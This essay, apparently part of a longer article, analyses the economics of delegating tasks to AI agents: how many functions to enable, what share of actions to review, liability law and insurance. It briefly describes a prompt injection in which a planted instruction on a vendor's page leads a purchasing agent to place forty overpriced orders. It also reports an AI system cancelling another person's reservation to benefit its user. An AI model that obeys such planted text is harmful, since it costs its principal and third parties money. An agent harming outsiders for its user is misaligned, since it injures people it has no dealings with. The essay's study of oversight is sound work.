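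If the forecast is right, firms learn from experience much as the owner with the payment agent did. They see the savings first, and the incident that changes their minds comes later. Gartner also warns against the opposite mistake of putting heavy controls on simple agents, which slows work down and leads employees to build their own agents without permission.

Few firms are giving up agents altogether. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*, the Gartner analyst Anushree Verma says that interest in using agents is still accelerating, but that projects without a tangible benefit will be hard to sustain. She thinks tools built for one workflow have an advantage over general assistants here, because a firm can measure whether they cut handling time or clear a backlog.

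That advantage may lead firms to cut the wrong projects. If an assistant saves each of the workshop's ten employees ten minutes a day, the time is worth about $11,000 a year at $30 an hour, but the saving doesn't appear in the accounts. A script that saves half as much on invoices would be easier to defend. Firms may therefore be reacting to what they can see both when they add an agent and when they cut one.

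### Telling informed choice from habit

People who choose deliberately should give an agent more freedom where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. Anthropic's February data partly fit this pattern. Of nearly a million actions by customer-built agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. This gap suggests that convenience influences which actions people oversee, though it doesn't prove that they were careless, because complex tasks aren't always riskier and long jobs are harder to approve step by step.

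A clearer test would compare how the same person treats different risks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, includes two suitable tasks: searching a folder for a tuition deadline, which does no harm if it goes wrong, and emailing a professor, which can't be undone. Someone who supervises both in the same way is probably following a habit. The researchers could also ask each person to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and how much harm a mistake would do, then compare the answers with the record, because someone who misjudges a risk by a factor of ten can't weigh it properly.

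The companies could learn even more by testing their own settings. Anthropic could show a random group of users what their agent did in the past month, then ask them to choose between manual approval and auto mode, with neither selected in advance. In the invented example, 85% of users have automated review when it is the default. If about 85% of the people who had to choose also picked it, the default would match what users want. If only 40% did, most of the 85% would have it only because they hadn't changed the default. The company should repeat the question a few months later, since people may choose differently after a near miss.

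The owner can do something similar by disconnecting all eight functions and reconnecting each one only when a job requires it. At five minutes each, reconnecting all of them would take 40 minutes, or $20 of her time. A month is too short for chores that come up twice a year, so she would have to leave a function off for at least six months before deciding she doesn't need it.

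## Where further delegation stops paying

With all eight functions disconnected, the workshop owner can decide which ones to restore. The assistant as a whole may be well worth its cost even if some of its functions aren't. She should restore a function only if the benefit it adds exceeds the added running costs, checking costs and expected harm. Likewise, she should drop a review only if the time she saves is worth more than the extra harm she expects.

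### Four functions out of eight

Suppose she ranks the functions by usefulness. The first is worth $40 a month, the second $40/2, the third $40/3, and so on. Each costs $1 a month to run, plus $2 for every function the assistant already has. The $2 covers the extra checking and the harm that each new combination makes possible.

| Function | Added benefit per month | Added cost per month | Net gain so far |
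|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $40.00 | $1 | $39.00 |
| 2nd | $20.00 | $3 | $56.00 |
| 3rd | $13.33 | $5 | $64.33 |
| 4th | $10.00 | $7 | $67.33 |
| 5th | $8.00 | $9 | $66.33 |
| 6th | $6.67 | $11 | $62.00 |
| 7th | $5.71 | $13 | $54.71 |
| 8th | $5.00 | $15 | $44.71 |

Delegation stops paying after the fourth function. With all eight, she still comes out $44.71 ahead each month, but she would gain another $22.62 by removing the last four. She could easily miss this because the arrangement still makes money overall.

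Removing any one of the eight functions saves $15, because its seven combinations disappear with it. Each removal makes the remaining functions cheaper to keep, so if she starts with the least useful, she should stop after removing four. She should keep the third function, even though it is worth less than the $15 she would save by removing it first.

If she halves the cost of each combination to $1, six functions pay, since the sixth brings in $6.67 and costs $6. Six would also pay if a better model doubled the value of every function. Free computing would help much less, because removing the $1 running cost would only let the fifth function break even.

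She could also divide the work between two agents. One agent with six functions costs $36 a month, but two agents with three each cost $18 in total, for a net gain of $80. This is $12.67 more than the best single assistant's net gain, enough to pay for 25 minutes a month of copying information between them.

The rule can stop her too early when functions are worth more together than separately. The fifth and sixth functions together bring in $14.67 and cost $20. If having both makes possible a job worth another $6, she should add both, even though either one alone would lose money.

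### The share of actions to leave unreviewed

The second decision is how much the agent may do without review. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length preprint, give a formula for the expected cost per action:

*T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a(1 + βa)*

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In the book's example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page that contains a planted instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one.

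Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves *c* and adds *h* + 2β*ha* in harm. The two are equal at the cheapest share:

*a\* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)*

Darapaneni and colleagues set β at 1.5 and report that an agent whose harm per action (*h*) is a third of the review cost (*c*) should act without review 78% of the time. Their formula actually gives 67% for that ratio, and gives 78% when *h* is 0.3 times *c*. When *h* is 0.8 times *c*, only 8% of actions should go unreviewed, and when *h* is at least as large as *c*, none should.

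Under the book's own formula, reviewing nothing minimizes cost when *h* is no more than *c* ÷ (1 + 2β), which is a quarter of the review cost at β = 1.5. The formula therefore doesn't support the book's further claim that full autonomy is never worthwhile if errors spread at all.

Unchecked mistakes by the workshop's filing agent cost 20 cents per invoice, and reviews cost 50. If each mistake affects only its own invoice, the owner should review nothing. But if the agent copies the account it used for a supplier's previous invoice, one wrong entry leads to others. At β = 1.5, she should then leave half the invoices unreviewed, at an average cost of 42.5 cents per invoice. Reviewing everything or nothing would cost 50 cents per invoice, so reviewing half saves her $11.25 a month. If β were below 0.75, reviewing nothing would again be cheapest.

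Nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. The owner could in principle estimate them from her own records. If unreviewed invoices cost her 26 cents each when she left 20% unreviewed, and 44 cents each when she left 80% unreviewed, then *h* is 20 cents and β is 1.5. But 20% of a month's invoices is only 30, with one or two mistakes among them, so she would need years of records.

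### When to check everything or nothing

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the formula no longer gives an answer between reviewing every action and reviewing none. The owner should review every action if the harm exceeds the review cost, and none otherwise.

This applies to actions that are all alike. When they differ, she can decide separately for each one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for data that software reads from documents. A review is worthwhile only if

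*chance of being right < 1 − error rate after review − (review cost ÷ loss if wrong)*

For an $8,000 payment that costs $2 to check, the threshold is 99.97%, and for filing it is 90%. As before, she should check the payments and leave the filing unchecked.

She can also use the rule to decide which payments to check. If a misdirected payment is lost in full and the agent is equally reliable on all payments, a review is worth its cost for payments above about $404. Her current practice of personally approving only those above $500 is therefore nearly right for honest mistakes. It works less well against fraud, because someone who learned the limit could send several invoices for $490.

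The owner's time may also be worth more than $30 an hour when other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for delays to other tasks in its rule for reviewing AI drafts, and recommends skipping the review when the risk of an error is low enough compared with the delay. If a backlog of quotes doubles the value of her time, the payment limit rises from $404 to $808.

A review can also be partial. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers, in separate Claude Code sessions, decided how thoroughly to check drafts. Their instructions said that a lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average compared with no check if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

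Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that rate. They would have done better with a partial check. A single lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts. If 5% of drafts are faulty, the average time lost per draft is 30 minutes with no checking, 27 with a full check and about 23 with one lookup. The catch rates come from only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and the experiment didn't test people. Still, the owner could save time by checking only the account number, where an error would do her the most harm.

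### What moves the stopping point

If her bank could recover 95% of misdirected money, the expected loss on an unreviewed $8,000 payment would fall from $40 to $2, about the price of a review. Delaying each payment by a day might achieve this, but only if someone notices the mistake within that day.

Better models could make review unnecessary for some tasks but not others. If errors became ten times rarer, unreviewed filing would cost 2 cents per invoice, and she could stop reviewing it even if mistakes spread widely. But an unreviewed $8,000 payment would still carry an expected loss of $4, twice the cost of checking it. She should keep reviewing these payments until the agent errs less than about once in 4,000. This threshold is stricter than the one in 2,900 at which an unchecked agent beats doing the work by hand, because she can also let the agent do the work and check it.

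When review costs less, the owner should leave less work unreviewed. Suppose a better screen layout cuts the cost of reviewing an invoice from 50 cents to 25, while errors still spread at β = 1.5. The owner should then leave 8% of invoices unreviewed instead of half. Her total cost per invoice falls from 42.5 cents to just under 25, which may make it worthwhile to delegate other tasks that were too expensive to check.

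### Losses too rare to appear in the records

Expected harm is an average, so it can be low even when one possible loss would close the workshop. Suppose one function wastes $7 every month, while another loses $84,000 in a single event that happens once in 1,000 years on average. Both have an expected harm of $7 a month.

If the owner has $100,000 in all, the second function is much worse. Economists often account for this by using the logarithm of wealth, which makes a loss count for more when it takes a larger share of what someone has. By that measure, the small chance of losing $84,000 is as bad as paying about $15 every month. The fourth function in the table brings in $10 and costs $7. If the $7 consisted entirely of this risk, it would count as about $15, which is more than the function brings in, so she should stop at three.

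She is unlikely to learn of such a risk from experience, but she can limit the damage without knowing how likely it is. If the assistant can pay only from a separate account that holds $5,000, it can lose at most $5,000 rather than $84,000.

Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on such protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, according to a result by Gordon and Loeb that Darapaneni and colleagues borrow from computer security. In the earlier example, an assistant with eight functions lost $64 a year to takeovers on average, so the owner should spend no more than about $24 a year preventing them, which is less than an hour of her time is worth.

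The 37% figure works better as a rule of thumb than as a limit. It assumes that each extra dollar spent on protection reduces the risk by less than the last, but some protections remove most of a risk at once. The $600 varnish test, for example, was worth buying even though it cost 60% of the expected loss it prevented.

### When other people bear the harm

The owner counts only the costs she expects to pay. Suppose each combination of functions costs her $2 a month, as before, and also exposes her customers to $2 of expected harm, for example through leaked addresses. Adding the fourth function then gains her a net $3 but exposes her customers to another $6 of expected harm. She still stops at four, although three would be best for her and her customers combined.

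The same happens with reviews. If an unreviewed action does her harm equal to 0.3 times the review cost and β is 1.5, she leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If it does the same amount of harm to someone else, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed, for the two of them together, is only 22%.

An agent sometimes helps its user by harming someone else. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* mentions an AI system that canceled another person's reservation to get its user off a waiting list. A user who judges the agent by whether she got a place would see this as a success. In the purchasing example, the rival vendor lost forty orders because of an agent it had no dealings with.

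Delegation can also benefit others. Suppose delegating the fifth function lost the owner $1 a month but saved her suppliers $2 by settling their questions sooner, and harmed nobody else. Stopping at four would then be too early, because the owner and her suppliers together would gain $1 a month from the fifth. Darapaneni and colleagues count effects on outsiders only as a cost, and say that a complete account would subtract the benefits from that cost.

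### Liability for what an agent does

If an owner has to pay for the harm her agent does to others, she will stop delegating closer to the point that is best for everyone. Darapaneni and colleagues draw on Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can reduce it, any that don't have to pay will probably do too little. With an agent, those parties may include the model's developer, the company that built the product, and the firm that uses it.

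The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early decision about the firm that uses the system. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But on another page of its website, the airline said it didn't accept claims after travel.

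Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The customer, Moffatt, received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

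If the workshop's assistant promises a customer a refund, the owner would be unwise to count on blaming the assistant. But this was a small-claims decision in British Columbia, which courts elsewhere don't have to follow, and the chatbot only gave information. The claim also depended on negligence, so a firm that had taken reasonable care might have won. Many people wouldn't spend over a year pursuing $651. If only one misled passenger in ten did, the airline would pay about $81 on average for each $651 of harm and have little reason to test its chatbot properly.

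The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) puts more of the cost on developers. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, and expressly counts software as a product. It makes no exception for AI, so it should cover agents that companies sell. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

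An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Several provisions suit agents well:

- A court must presume a defect, or that it caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this.
- A manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.
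- No contract can remove or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

But the directive covers natural persons only for death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't for professional use. A customer could claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs, but the workshop couldn't claim for the loss of its order book or for a misdirected payment. The directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's loss either, because it was purely financial.

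The directive could still affect the choice of varnish. A workshop that sells children's beds in the EU is liable as their manufacturer if a defective bed injures a child, whether a person or an AI agent chose the varnish. EU law already made manufacturers liable for defective furniture, so the more important change here is the addition of software. An owner who expects to pay for all of the harm, rather than a quarter of it, should buy the $600 test.

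An owner's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes an injured outsider. If a defect in the agent and the owner's failure to review its work together injure a customer, the customer can claim the full amount from the developer. Developers therefore have a reason to build in safeguards that owners would otherwise skip. The customer may also have a claim against the owner under national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

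### Insurance for agents

Liability has less effect on an owner who can't pay for all the harm her assistant might cause. If the assistant has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing $500,000 of harm to others, the expected harm is $500 a year. An owner with $100,000 can lose no more than that, so her expected loss is only $100 a year. Insurance can correct this if the premium reflects the full $500.

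Insurance can also make people delegate too much. The owner would save $300 a month by dropping her reviews of 150 payments, but expected losses would rise by $5,940. If her policy covered those losses and her premium stayed the same, she would keep the $300 and the insurer would bear the $5,940. An insurer that knew about the change would raise her premium by at least $5,940, so she would continue reviewing the payments.

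Much of firms' current insurance doesn't work this way. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that, according to the broker Aon, more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes them. Insurers can hardly charge more for an unsupervised agent if they don't know that the firm has one.

Some insurers are responding by excluding AI from their policies. Carrier Management (2026) describes three optional exclusions from Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use. Together, these remove general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. In July, Verisk didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors. Hindustan Times reports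 that Verisk is also considering exclusions for AI agents.

These clauses could leave the workshop uninsured for losses it expects to be covered. If an agent chose the varnish that injured a child, the insurer might argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. As of July, no leading court decision had addressed how to read the exclusions. Some insurers use their own definitions, which include autonomous agents. A speaker quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that the wording could exclude any loss in which AI played a role.

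Exclusions don't necessarily make firms more careful. They give an owner who could afford the loss a reason to review more, but if the owner couldn't afford it, they mostly leave the victim unpaid. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers who withdraw also can't offer lower premiums for good controls. Those discounts give firms a reason to adopt the controls, and the best ones can become standard practice.

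Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that covers both their own losses and claims by others. In one of Cowbell's examples, which is very similar to the case of the workshop's invoices, an agent misreads which bills have approval and pays some twice, and a supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money. The policy can also cover runaway computing bills and some injuries. Firms can buy the policy from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

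Cowbell considers how much authority a firm's AI tools have and how the firm monitors and controls them. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* also reports that insurers are starting to distinguish supervised AI from systems that run with little or no human intervention. If premiums come to reflect that difference, firms will pay more for insurance with each review they drop, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

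The firm that runs an agent may also be worse insured than the agent's victims. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a business attacked by an agent can probably claim on its own cyber policy, because such policies usually cover unauthorized access by anyone or anything. But the operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover the damage its agent did to others. If the victim's insurer pays and nobody recovers the money from the operator, other people bear the cost of the operator's delegation.

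Agents are also difficult to insure because many firms use the same few models, so one fault can cause losses at many firms at once. Suppose 10,000 workshops each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 million. If they all come from one shared fault, it will probably pay nothing for centuries and then owe $1 billion in one year. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will charge higher premiums to cover it.

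A report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company puts the direct losses from a severe AI event at around $100 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Although the figure is a scenario rather than a forecast, and comes from a company that insures AI, it gives some idea of why cover remains small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models, which would be plenty for a workshop but far too little for a large developer.

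The owner could ask an insurer for two quotes, one with her approval required on every payment above $404 and one without. If the quote without approvals costs more per month than the other by an amount greater than her saved time is worth, she should keep approving the payments. If the two quotes are the same, the insurer may not have looked closely at what her agent is allowed to do, and she should check whether the policy covers the agent's actions.
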